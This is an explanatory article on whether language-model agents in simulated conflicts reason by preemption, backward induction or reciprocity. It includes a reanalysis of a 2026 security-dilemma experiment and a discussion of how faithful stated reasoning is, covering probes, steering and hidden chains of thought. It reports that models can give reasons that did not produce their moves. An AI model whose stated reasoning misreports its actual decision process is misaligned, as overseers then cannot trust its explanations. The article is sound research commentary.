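# Do language-model agents reproduce strategic logics such as preemption, backward induction and reciprocity?

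## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

To create a language-model agent, an experimenter gives a language model a role, a set of rules and a history, then reads its text output as a move. Researchers have used such agents to play out simulated conflicts, from games with two possible moves to nuclear crises that run for many turns. The agents also explain their moves, and many of the explanations resemble the reasoning in international relations textbooks, such as striking first because the other side may be about to strike, working back from the last round, or repaying restraint with restraint.

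Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, drew a strong conclusion from explanations of this kind. After 320 games in which each agent could attack or do nothing, he wrote that the agents "reproduce recognizable strategic logics under controlled conditions". Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, asked much the same question about models playing rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. A strategic logic here is a pattern of reasoning that ties a choice to particular features of a conflict, so that changing one of those features should change the choice in a known direction.

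The claim that language-model agents reproduce a strategic logic combines at least three claims. The first is that the agents' choices respond to the features of a situation that the logic treats as important. The second is that the reasoning they write down is what produced the choice, and the third is that this reasoning resembles the reasoning of human leaders. Any one of these could be true without the others. A model trained on a lot of strategic writing could produce a good paragraph on preemption whatever had led it to attack, and a model could respond to a known last round exactly as theory predicts through a process no human would use.

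One reason the question matters is that researchers can run wargames cheaply with language-model agents. League and Dawson (2026) explain in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that wargames with human players are hard to turn into experiments. Nobody can fully control for the players' backgrounds, their mental and physical state varies from day to day, and even a well-funded programme can't run enough games to separate all these influences. With software players, researchers can repeat the same crisis as often as their computing budget allows. Chupilkin adds that laboratory studies with people rarely show the reasoning that comes before a decision, whereas his agents supply some every round. If this written reasoning has little to do with the agents' choices, it loses most of its value, but the games are still cheap to repeat.

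The other reason is that governments already use these models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. In a newer Pentagon project, AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, while the commanders keep every decision, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Neither system lets a model choose between war and peace, but an officer who receives a recommendation with reasons attached has to decide how much weight to give those reasons. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations invite too much deference.

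### How a language model plays a game

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It works in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

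To turn a language model into a player, the experimenter describes the game in a prompt, which the model then continues. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarises an early and influential design. Each of eight "nation agents" received background on a country and was told that it made decisions in that country's military and foreign policy. On every turn, an agent wrote up to 250 words of reasoning and then picked up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade negotiations to launching nuclear weapons. A separate model described the consequences, and the experimenters added these to the next turn's prompts. Chupilkin's much shorter prompt fits on a page, offers two actions, and asks for the action, a message and reasoning in separate labelled fields. A few lines of code can then pick out the action and work out what happens next.

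In designs like these, the model has no memory of the game apart from the prompt. The experimenter chooses what the prompt includes about earlier rounds, so the record of play is part of the experimental conditions, as are the wording of the rules and even the names of the moves.

Because the software draws tokens partly at random, the same prompt can lead to attack on one run and restraint on the next, so researchers report rates over many runs. Chupilkin ran 20 games for each combination of model and condition, which is enough to detect only large differences. For example, if the true attack rate under some condition is 50%, about 96% of 20-game batches will contain between 6 and 14 attacks.

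### What the experimenter can read

A model generates text in order, so each token can depend only on earlier text. An explanation written before the move can therefore help to produce it, but one written afterward cannot, however sensible it sounds. The Stanford nation agents and Payne's agents wrote their reasoning first, while Chupilkin's prompt lists the action field before the reasoning field. The term "stated reasoning" covers both kinds of explanation.

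Chain of thought has a narrower meaning. It is text that a model generates before its answer and can use in reaching it. Sometimes the experimenter asks for this text and reads it as part of the answer. Many recent models produce it without being asked, in a separate channel that the experimenter can see much less of. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, Claude works through a problem before answering and uses that work in its answer, but developers never receive the raw text. They can get a summary written by a different model, though on the newest Claude models only if they ask for it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers pay for the reasoning tokens and likewise cannot see them, but may request a summary.

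Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the later Claude 4 models return a summary, according to the Amazon Web Services page *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Researchers who run a model with public weights on their own machines can still read every token.

When a current commercial model plays a wargame, it may produce a hidden chain of thought, which another model may summarize, and an explanation inside its visible answer. In Chupilkin's experiment, "private reasoning" refers to the explanation in the visible answer, though the phrase could easily be taken to mean the hidden chain of thought. The explanation is private only in the sense that the opposing agent does not see it. Chupilkin describes the logs as text generated under experimental instructions and does not claim that they work like human introspection. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the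 degree to which stated reasoning reports what actually produced a choice.

### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

Most of the experiments use a very small game. Two sides choose at the same time whether to attack or hold back, so each side has four possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual labels for the payoffs as T for temptation, R for reward, P for punishment and S for "sucker". In the prisoner's dilemma, these are commonly set to 5, 3, 1 and 0. Swapping the values of T and R produces a different game, the stag hunt.

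| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| T: it attacks, the other holds back | 5 | 3 |
| R: both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| P: both attack | 1 | 1 |
| S: it holds back, the other attacks | 0 | 0 |

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, played once by two sides that each choose to attack or hold back. Attacking brings a side 5 rather than 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other side attacks. Attacking is better in both cases, so a player doesn't need to guess what the other will do. Game theorists say that attacking dominates holding back.

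An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual attack is an equilibrium because a side that switched to restraint would see its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not, since either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by attacking. The game is a dilemma because mutual attack is its only equilibrium, so two sides that each choose well get 1 apiece when they could have had 3.

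In the stag hunt, a player's best choice depends on what the other side does. If the other side holds back, restraint brings 5 and attack only 3, but if it attacks, restraint brings 0 and attack 1. So mutual restraint and mutual attack are both equilibria, and which one a player should aim for depends on how likely it thinks an attack is. If that probability is *p*, holding back is worth 5(1 − *p*) on average and attacking is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*. A player who cares only about its own payoff should attack when *p* is greater than two thirds and hold back when it is lower.

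The motives for attacking also differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, both the chance to get 5 instead of 3 and the risk of getting 0 are reasons to attack. In the stag hunt, only the defensive reason remains. Explanations that mention fear should therefore be weighed differently in the two games.

The argument from dominance needs only the ranking of the payoffs, so any four numbers in the order T, R, P, S would give the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats the payoffs as ranks, and Chupilkin gave his agents the prisoner's dilemma ranking in words, without numbers. The stag hunt's ranking implies that the game has some threshold, but whether that threshold is two-thirds depends on the particular numbers.

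Repetition also makes the size of the payoffs matter again. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma runs for three rounds and an attack in the first round leads to mutual attack in the other two. The attacker collects 5, 1 and 1, a total of 7, but would have collected 9 if both sides had shown restraint in every round. Attack is the better choice in a single round, but not necessarily in a repeated game, at least while neither side knows which round will be the last.

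### The security dilemma and the idea of a mechanism

Political scientists used these games to model a problem between states. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the fact that no authority above states can make and enforce laws among them. Even a state that wants only to keep what it has must therefore protect itself, and the security dilemma is that many ways of doing so make other states less safe. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended. Other states also cannot rely on a government's present good intentions, because it cannot bind its successors.

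Officials have sometimes ranked outcomes in this way. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson reasoned that if only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage; if only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage; and if both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off. He concluded in favour of building. He never considered the case where neither side built, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

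Jervis then asks what makes cooperation more or less likely. His answer describes what theorists call a mechanism, in which changing one condition should shift behaviour in a direction the theory predicts. Cooperation should become more likely when R or S rises, when T or P falls, or when each side becomes more confident that the other will cooperate. He particularly emphasises S, the payoff from being exploited. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions. Waiting was too dangerous for Austria, which had strong powers on its borders, and its chancellor Metternich claimed a right to supervise the internal affairs of weaker neighbours.

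The stag hunt illustrates this mechanism if S rises from 0 to 0.5, so that a surprise attack does less damage, and the other payoffs stay the same. Attacking is then the better choice only if the other side is more than 80 per cent likely to attack, up from 67 per cent. A player who estimates that likelihood at 75 per cent should switch from attack to restraint. The same change has no effect on the choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because attack still dominates. Jervis therefore works with the stag hunt and with repeated plays of the prisoner's dilemma.

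Later theorists paid closer attention to what repetition makes possible. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, discusses strategies of reciprocity and ways to lengthen "the shadow of the future", the influence of expected later rounds on a player's current choice. He adds that, in practice, a state must be able to tell whether the other side has cooperated or defected.

Three strategic logics from this tradition recur in the explanations that language-model agents write, and each depends on a different condition. Preemption means attacking because one expects to be attacked soon and it is better to strike first. Backward induction means solving a game from its last round to its first, taking the best choice at each step, so it needs a last round that the players know about. Reciprocity means returning good for good and ill for ill, which requires some knowledge of the other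 side's earlier moves.

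## What it takes for a justification to track a strategic logic

Suppose an agent attacks in one of these games and writes, "I attack to avoid the worst outcome." The sentence sounds like preemption. Four steps lead from it to the conclusion that the agent reasoned as a frightened government would:

1. Fit: the words express the logic.
2. Responsiveness: the agent's choices change with the features that the logic treats as important, and not with others.
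3. Faithfulness: the reasons in the text are what produced the choice.
4. Likeness: human decision-makers reach such choices by a similar process.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails.

Even fit takes some care to judge, because the example sentence fits two logics. Preemption depends on how likely the other side is to attack. But "avoid the worst outcome" also sums up the maximin rule, under which a player chooses the action whose worst possible result is least bad, however unlikely that result is. If the other side in the previous section's stag hunt has a 10 per cent chance of attacking, restraint is worth 4.5 on average and attack 2.8, so fear of attack is not a good reason to strike. A maximin player strikes anyway, because attack brings at least 1 and restraint may bring 0. In one of Chupilkin's games, GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff" and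 described attack as the maximin choice. Chupilkin counted precautionary and preemptive reasoning as one category, so his totals don't show how often each logic appeared.

An agent's justification may fit preemption perfectly while its behavior fails on responsiveness, for instance if it attacks just as often when the other side is almost certain to hold back.

Choices can also respond to the right features without stated reasons. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four models play 144 two-player games, one for every way in which two players can strictly rank four outcomes. Three of the models answered with a letter and wrote no reasoning, yet their choices followed the payoffs. If those models had added reasons, the reasons might have fitted the choices well without having caused them.

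A model can reason differently from a person even when the text it wrote did produce its move. In his 1903 memorandum on railways, Nicholson left out the case in which neither side built. A model that wrote out all four outcomes, compared them and chose accordingly would be following its stated reasoning, but that reasoning would be quite unlike Nicholson's. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) suggests that people who meet an unfamiliar game imagine a little quick, shallow play. A model could reach the same judgments without simulating play in this way.

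### Four ways to arrive at the same sentence

The agent may have estimated how likely the other side was to attack, compared the payoffs, and concluded that attacking was the better choice. If so, its attack rate in a stag hunt should fall when the experimenter makes an attack by the other side less likely or less damaging.

The model may instead have recalled both the conclusion and its justification from a textbook. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found signs of recall in Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that did well on textbook games. On tables of random payoffs with no familiar name attached, it came close to an equilibrium in 34 per cent of games with two actions per side and 2 per cent of games with five. Showing it three solved examples lowered the 34 per cent to 10. However, the random games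 required probabilities for both players in a strict format, which is harder than naming a move.

A cleaner test changes a familiar game so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, and people tend to turn down offers below about a third. In the changed version, rejection paid the responder 40, so the responder should reject anything lower. Of twelve models with public weights, only one put its threshold in the right place, and it was the only one trained specifically to reason. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as people tend to do in the normal game, even though rejecting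 them would have paid more. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models.

A justification can track a strategic logic even if the agent is recalling a rule, as an officer who has read Jervis might, so long as the agent applies that rule to the situation it is in. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, make the strongest case that agents do this. Their models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against classic strategies, a random player and other language models, in matches that could end after any round with a stated probability. The models gave their reasoning before each move, almost 32,000 times. Because the research literature contains no winning strategy for such a mixed and uncertain contest, Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning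 was integral to the decisions rather than a by-product. Their design makes it hard for a model to recall a complete answer, but the models could still have relied on a remembered rule of thumb, such as "defect if the match will probably end soon", or on a computation that never appears in the text.

The justification may also come from the prompt. Chupilkin's prompt labels each of the four outcomes, from "Best" to "Worst", and "Worst" is the label for holding back while the other side attacks. The example sentence is little more than a paraphrase of that line. Prompts can also affect choices in ways unrelated to strategy. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fell by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama-3.1.

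Effects that large were rare. Across Bin Tareaf's repeated games, changes that only rearranged the same information had a detectable effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, against 56 of 111 for changes to what the models were told or how they had to answer. Models that reason before answering may be steadier still. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) used 12 versions of the prompt for matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When the models reasoned first and the payoffs favoured one action, the version mattered in 3 of 42 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. Suggestion by the prompt is therefore a weaker explanation for the behaviour of recent reasoning models than for that of small models that answer at once.

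Lastly, the agent may have a standing preference for attack and write a reason to suit it. In Bin Tareaf's study, Qwen3-8B had a fixed tendency to accept instead. It took every offer under both sets of rules, including offers of 10 points when rejection would have earned 40. A justification can look sensible in a game where the fixed tendency happens to be right. Chupilkin's prompt asks for the reasons after the action, so his agents could have written them to suit a fixed preference.

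### What each kind of evidence can establish

Coding the texts, or sorting them into categories by content, helps assess fit. Chupilkin used recurring phrases to assign each explanation to one of four strategic categories or to a remainder. The counts show which considerations the agents mention and how the mix changes between conditions. One of his markers for precautionary reasoning was talk of avoiding the worst outcome, so an explanation could be placed in that category because it echoed the prompt. He suggests comparing his rules with the judgment of blind human coders. That would catch misclassified texts, but a coder who sees only the text still cannot tell whether it was related to the move.

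A good test of responsiveness changes both features that matter under the strategic logic and features that are irrelevant to it. Chupilkin doubts that researchers should demand stability under every rewording, because nobody can sample from all possible prompts and a seemingly trivial change may turn the game into a different one. He is right about rewording in general, but the order in which a prompt lists two actions is irrelevant under any strategic logic, and researchers can easily reverse it.

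Overall rates can mislead because an agent that always attacks will look like a perfect preemptor in every condition where preemption recommends attack. Bin Tareaf had the same problem with models that rejected nearly every offer, so he looked for the offer at which each model switched from rejection to acceptance. An equivalent test for preemption would vary the likelihood of the opponent attacking in small steps and find where the agent switches to attacking first.

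Editing the reasoning text can help test whether it is faithful. The experimenter stops the model before it moves, replaces "they will probably attack" with "they will probably hold back", and lets it continue. If the move changes, the text can influence the choice, and if it stays the same, something else probably determined it. The method requires text that comes before the move and that the experimenter can edit, so it can't be used on hidden chains of thought. It also shows the effect of the edited text, which may differ from the effect of the original.

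Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A probe is a simple statistical model that learns to predict some quantity from these numbers, such as which action the payoffs favour. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the language model may never use it. Researchers can also steer the model by altering its activations, then check whether its choices change.

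Ferraz and colleagues did both with two versions of the model Qwen2.5, one of which had extra training to follow instructions. The two versions made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases, and a probe could read the incentive from either version's activations. But only in the version with extra training did the internal signal help to predict choices after controlling for the payoffs. So two models can hold the same information and behave almost identically while that information plays a different part in their choices. When the researchers amplified the signal in nine games where each side had a dominant action, both versions gave the favoured action a higher probability every time, but the evidence for an effect on their final choices was inconclusive.

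*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applied the same tools to games with hidden information, including a form of poker. In four of five tasks, probes recovered hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or cards, more accurately than the models stated them. Steering the activations toward a belief changed the models' moves only weakly, and writing the same belief into the prompt changed them more. This complicates any claim about preemption, because the likelihood of attack that an agent writes down may differ from the one its activations encode, and the agent may not act reliably on either.

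### Whether prediction is enough

A researcher could reasonably study only responsiveness and not the inner process. The economist Milton Friedman made the classic argument for doing so in a 1953 essay. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later book of the same name about the essay, describes it as the most cited and most controversial piece on method in twentieth-century economics. Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the shots very well by assuming that the player knows the mathematics of angles and calculates each one, even though no player does this. Because every theory leaves things out, Friedman thought it made sense to ask only whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose, not whether its assumptions are realistic. He also expected the predictions to keep working, because a player who could not match the formulas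 fairly closely would not be an expert, and a firm that strayed far from maximum profit would not stay in business.

Applied to language models, the argument is that an agent that attacks more as S falls behaves as if it followed Jervis's mechanism. Knowing this is enough to predict its next move.

Critics reply that a theory can predict well and still explain nothing. An article in Mises Wire, the magazine of a free-market advocacy institute, gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning objects released. According to the article, Friedman's view implies that the phlogiston theory's only fault was that its predictions were not accurate enough, whereas it should also count against the theory that nobody ever found phlogiston and that the theory of elements explains much else.

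The critics' case is strongest when a prediction has to hold in new conditions. The simple formula for falling bodies works for a ball but not for a feather, and someone who understands air resistance knows this before dropping either. Similarly, an agent that calculates and an agent that recalls may play a familiar game identically but play differently when the payoffs change, as Bin Tareaf's models did. Friedman's answer was that a theory must specify where it works, and he preferred theories that cover more cases. He would treat the behaviour under new payoffs as one more prediction to check.

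That is a fair answer, but his argument does not transfer well to language-model agents. Billiard players and firms drop out if they get poor results, but general-purpose language models have gone through no obvious equivalent selection for handling international crises, so there is less reason to expect a good fit in ten conditions to carry over to the eleventh. The argument also gives no support to the agents' written reasons. Friedman thought a billiard player's account of his method was beside the point, since the player may say that he "just figures it out". Researchers who defend their agents on "as if" grounds therefore give up the link between choices and private reasoning, which Chupilkin calls a central advantage of his approach.

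### If the model is playing a character

Agents in wargames play a part by design. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that everything a chatbot writes is best understood as role play. The model continues the text as the character in the prompt plausibly would. Many characters remain possible at the start, and the growing text narrows them down. They compare this to a game of twenty questions, where a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model can just give answers that agree with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

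On this view, a justification that fits a strategic logic is almost no evidence that it tracks that logic. Leaders in memoirs and novels who strike first tend to say they had no choice, and a model playing such a leader will write something similar.

Responsiveness to payoffs is stronger evidence, but a good imitation of a strategist would respond to them too. On the role-play view, a choice may also come partly from the character and partly from the model's own habits. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined this at 3,846 decision points for characters from 40 stories, comparing what the character did with what the same model did without the character's personality and goals. On about three choices in four, the model's default was already within what the character's description would support. Where the two differed, the model's default was more cautious. Another model did the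 labelling, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Still, restraint that looks like a fictional president's policy may be the model's default, which researchers can check by running the same crisis without the president.

The twenty questions example suggests a simple check for faithfulness. The experimenter keeps the attack fixed and has the model explain it many times. If the model gives fear of attack as the reason in some explanations and a chance for easy gains in others, it probably had no settled reason to report. Consistent explanations would be less conclusive, because the same prompt might produce the same excuse every time.

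Reasoning that comes before the answer can also fail to explain it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its thinking, opened its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias toward "No" in answers to simple arithmetic questions. They also leave open whether a chain of thought is part of the character's behaviour, as its thoughts would be, or a computation that helps the model portray the character. In the second case, it could shape the move without being the reasoning of the leader the model plays.

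The idea that models role-play gives reasons both for and against expecting their reasoning to resemble a human's. Shanahan and colleagues stress how different a text predictor is from a person who learned language by living among other people. Marks and colleagues think that a model has to represent a character's beliefs and goals to predict what the character will do, and they cite evidence that models use the same internal representations for the assistant as for human characters in their training text. If they are right, some of what happens inside an agent may resemble human reasoning. But it would resemble the reasoning of humans as the written record presents them, and leaders have had time to tidy up their motives in that record. The resemblance may also be short-lived. Bin Tareaf's models also played a game in which four players decide how much to pay into a common pool. Eight of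 eleven models matched the average human contribution in the first round, and none did in the last.

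## The repeated security-dilemma experiment of 2026

Chupilkin changed one feature of a conflict at a time and recorded whether language-model agents attacked more or less often. The four models were GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. Each model played against copies of itself, with 20 games under each of four conditions, for a total of 320 games.

### The rules

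In the baseline condition, two agents simultaneously choose between attacking and doing nothing. The prompt ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma and describes the number of rounds as unknown, but the program stops after 10.

Any attack ends the game, so the other side can't retaliate. An agent that reaches round 2 has to infer that neither side attacked in round 1, because its prompt contains only its own earlier actions, messages and reasoning.

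Each of the three variations changes one thing. In the first, a third agent joins, and an agent's worst outcome becomes doing nothing while at least one of the others attacks. In the second, the agents learn that there are exactly 10 rounds, which was already the program's limit. In the third, the agents can post public messages, which both sides can read from the next round onward. The messages are not binding, so an agent may promise peace and still attack.

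Chupilkin ranked the outcomes in words because numbers would have been arbitrary and might have encouraged the models to do arithmetic. A ranking may not prevent arithmetic, though. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) also replaced the numbers in a prisoner's dilemma with a ranking, and found that the models filled in standard payoffs and calculated with those. Chupilkin's agents may have done this less, because the prompt in the other study gave each agent a percentage for how similar the other agent was, which invites calculation.

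The prompt also doesn't explain how the ranked payoffs add up over several rounds, or what anyone receives after a war. If payoffs are simply summed and nothing follows an attack, two peaceful rounds worth 3 each beat a successful surprise attack worth 5, but it takes four to beat an attack worth 10. Attacking at once and holding back for ten rounds can therefore both be sensible, and the models did split in this way. GPT-5 argued that attack was the safest choice, while Sonnet wrote that it was testing whether cooperation would work, and later described attack as giving up a stream of second-best outcomes for a single best one.

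### How often the games ended in war

Chupilkin counted a game as a war if anyone attacked in any round. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war. The figures for single models follow from the averages and differences he reports.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95 | 90 | 75 | 0 | 65 |
| Third agent | 100 | 100 | 95 | 30 | 81.3 |
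| Known end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public messages | 90 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 42.5 |

The overall war rates move as theory predicts in all three variations. The known end has the clearest effect, mostly because of Sonnet, which went from 0 wars in 20 games to 20. The other three models already went to war so often in the baseline that their rates had much less room to rise.

The effects of the third agent and of messages varied more across models than the totals suggest. Each cell had 20 games, so one game changes the war rate by 5 percentage points. GPT-5 had one more war with the third agent and one fewer with messages. The third agent added two wars for Gemini, four for GPT-5 Mini and six for Sonnet. Only Sonnet's increase, from 0 to 6, is hard to attribute to chance. If the third agent made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 50. Messages prevented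 eight wars for Gemini and nine for GPT-5 Mini. Sonnet had no wars without messages, so its count could not fall.

### How many agents attacked

A game counts as a war if at least one agent attacks, so the war rate can rise simply because a game has more agents. Chupilkin also published the number of attackers in each war, which gives the share of agents that attacked. The last column below is calculated from his published counts and does not appear in his paper.

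| Condition | Wars | Began in round 1 | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 | 51 | 25 | 27 | – | 79 of 160 (49.4%) |
| Third agent | 65 | 59 | 14 | 18 | 33 | 149 of 240 (62.1%) |
| Known end | 80 | 60 | 28 | 52 | – | 132 of 160 (82.5%) |
| Public messages | 34 | 33 | 27 | 7 | – | 41 of 160 (25.6%) |

The conditions rank in the same order by the share of agents that attacked, but the results are less extreme. Only about half the agents attacked in the baseline. In the games with a known end, all of which ended in war, 28 of 160 agents had not yet attacked when the other side did.

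The third agent's effect is even smaller once one accounts for the added chance that someone attacks. In the baseline, 75 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's games ended in war, as expected if each of the two agents attacked half the time (1 − 0.5² = 0.75). Three such agents would produce war in 87.5 per cent of games (1 − 0.5³) without any of them becoming more likely to attack. The same calculation gives about 99 per cent for GPT-5, 97 for Gemini and 0 for Sonnet, for an average of 71 across the four models. So about 6 of the 16 percentage points between the two conditions can be explained without any change in the agents' behaviour, and Sonnet's six wars account for most of the rest. The calculation assumes that the agents choose independently, which is true in round 1, when nearly all the baseline wars began.

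Chupilkin treats the split between lone and joint attacks as a clue to the kind of conflict, and suggests, for example, that messages are especially good at reducing mutual first strikes. But joint attacks become more common whenever each agent attacks more often, even if the agents choose independently. Independent choices at the baseline attack rates would produce about 26 joint attacks, and there were 27. At the lower rates with messages, they would produce about 12, and there were 7. Most of the drop in joint attacks therefore follows from agents attacking less often, though messages may have had a small extra effect.

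### When the wars began

Most wars started in round 1, before the agents could read any messages from the other side. Almost all of the difference between the messaging condition and the baseline was already present in that round.

Peace broke down later when the games had a known end. Twenty of those games stayed peaceful past round 1. Of these, 18 broke down between rounds 3 and 9, and only one lasted until round 10.

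With three agents, two wars began in round 10, although the agents did not know that it was the last. Sonnet's reasoning in that condition described round 10 as a "natural focal point" for defecting together at the end. A model can guess that an experimenter will stop at a round number, so the agents were not completely ignorant of when the game would end.

### The robustness checks

Chupilkin checked his results in three ways, all using the same 320 games. He first compared the conditions within each model and found no model that went against the overall pattern. He then left out one model at a time, and the order of the conditions stayed the same. Without Sonnet, for instance, the war rates were 86.7 per cent in the baseline, 98.3 with a third agent, 100 with a known end and 56.7 with messages.

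The last check was a regression that allowed each model its own general level of aggression. It estimated the effect of a third agent at 16.3 points, a known end at 35 and messages at −22.5, with standard errors between 4.5 and 5.8. Because every model played the same number of games in every condition, these estimates must equal the differences between the overall rates, so the regression adds only the standard errors. These are small enough that chance is unlikely to explain the overall effects in these four models. But all the checks used one set of prompts, with the two actions always in the same order.

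Software can also misrecord a model's answer. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects the first release of a benchmark in which the software had recorded default values as if the models had chosen them. Models with hidden reasoning are especially prone to this error because they can use up their token limit before answering. Chupilkin's program also converts each answer into one of two valid moves. A hidden default is unlikely to explain Sonnet's peaceful record, since the same model attacked readily when told which round was last. Other researchers can check the remaining results once he releases the data and code, which he has promised to do before publication.

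### Sorting the reasons by phrase

Chupilkin used phrase rules to sort the agents' private reasoning, assigning a single dominant logic to what each agent wrote in each round.

In the baseline, 50.8 per cent of entries fell under cooperation with an unknown horizon, 27.9 per cent under precaution or preemption, 5.1 per cent under trust or signalling, and 1.2 per cent under backward induction. The remaining 15 per cent were unclear. With a third agent, precaution or preemption rose to 34.4 per cent and cooperation fell to 41.1 per cent. Backward induction rose to 27.3 per cent when the agents knew which round was last, and trust or signalling rose to 14 per cent when they could send messages. Chupilkin concludes that the changes to the game that shift the agents' behaviour also shift the reasons they give.

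These shares depend heavily on how long the games last. A peaceful baseline game produces 20 entries, one from each of two agents in each of 10 rounds, while a game that ends in war in round 1 produces two. So the 28 peaceful games supply 560 of about 666 baseline entries, and the 52 wars supply 106. Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline, wrote 400 of the entries, and GPT-5 wrote about 58. The finding that half of baseline reasoning concerns cooperation therefore largely reflects Sonnet's entries.

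The shares can also shift between conditions when no agent has changed its way of reasoning. With a third agent, only 15 games stayed peaceful, and the proportion of entries from peaceful games fell from 84 to 61 per cent. That alone could explain the drop in cooperative reasoning. When the end is known, the shares may instead understate a change in reasoning, because the 60 wars that began at once supply only 120 entries, while the 20 longer games supply 312. Backward induction accounts for about 118 entries in total. Nearly every agent in the quick wars could have used it, or only a scattered minority across all the games.

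The entries are also not independent evidence, because each agent's prompt includes its own earlier reasoning. A phrase from round 1 can therefore easily reappear nine more times.

Another problem with the precautionary label is that it shows how often danger came up, but not how often it led an agent to strike first. The label covers about 186 baseline entries, but the agents decided to attack only 79 times, so at least 107 of those entries accompanied a decision to do nothing. Some of these may still be classified correctly, since an agent can mention the danger of attack and decide to risk it, or hold back out of caution. Sonnet held back out of caution in the three-agent games, arguing that attacking might coincide with attacks by the others and leave it worse off.

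Chupilkin could easily fix both problems by comparing only the entries from round 1, so that every agent counts once, and then tabulating the labels against the moves.

GPT-5 openly argued for attack in 48.6 per cent of its public messages and proposed rules for keeping the peace, such as announcing any attack one round in advance, in 29.2 per cent. Sonnet favoured the language of trust and partnership, which it used in 37 per cent of its messages. GPT-5's percentages also need careful reading, because only two of its games with messages stayed peaceful, and those two produced about 40 of its roughly 76 messages. All of its proposed rules could have come from those two games.

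In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster notes that keyword codes "measure mentions rather than use". In his matching pennies experiment, when one outcome carried a very large prize, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose the action that could win it in 98 per cent of replies, but Gemini's reasoning contained some form of the word "equilibrium" every time and Luna's only 21 per cent of the time. Part of this gap may come from the providers' summaries of the reasoning. Foster also read 68 replies from four models in full. In 48 of them, the model worked out the equilibrium, which requires choosing at random with certain probabilities, and then argued for one action anyway. A keyword search would detect the equilibrium in such replies but not the model's failure to play it.

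### Using a model as the judge

A language model can do the sorting instead. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar another agent's decision-making was to their own, then had them play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, read each chain of thought and marked which of 17 justifications it contained. They took the method from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to sort agents' reasons for contributing or not contributing to a common pool into 15 strategies.

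In both studies, the judge could give a text several labels. An entry that weighs the danger of attack against the benefits of cooperation would get both labels, whereas Chupilkin's rules allow only one. A judge can also recognise an argument that doesn't use the expected words. Each game in the similarity study lasted one round, so peaceful games could not dominate the results.

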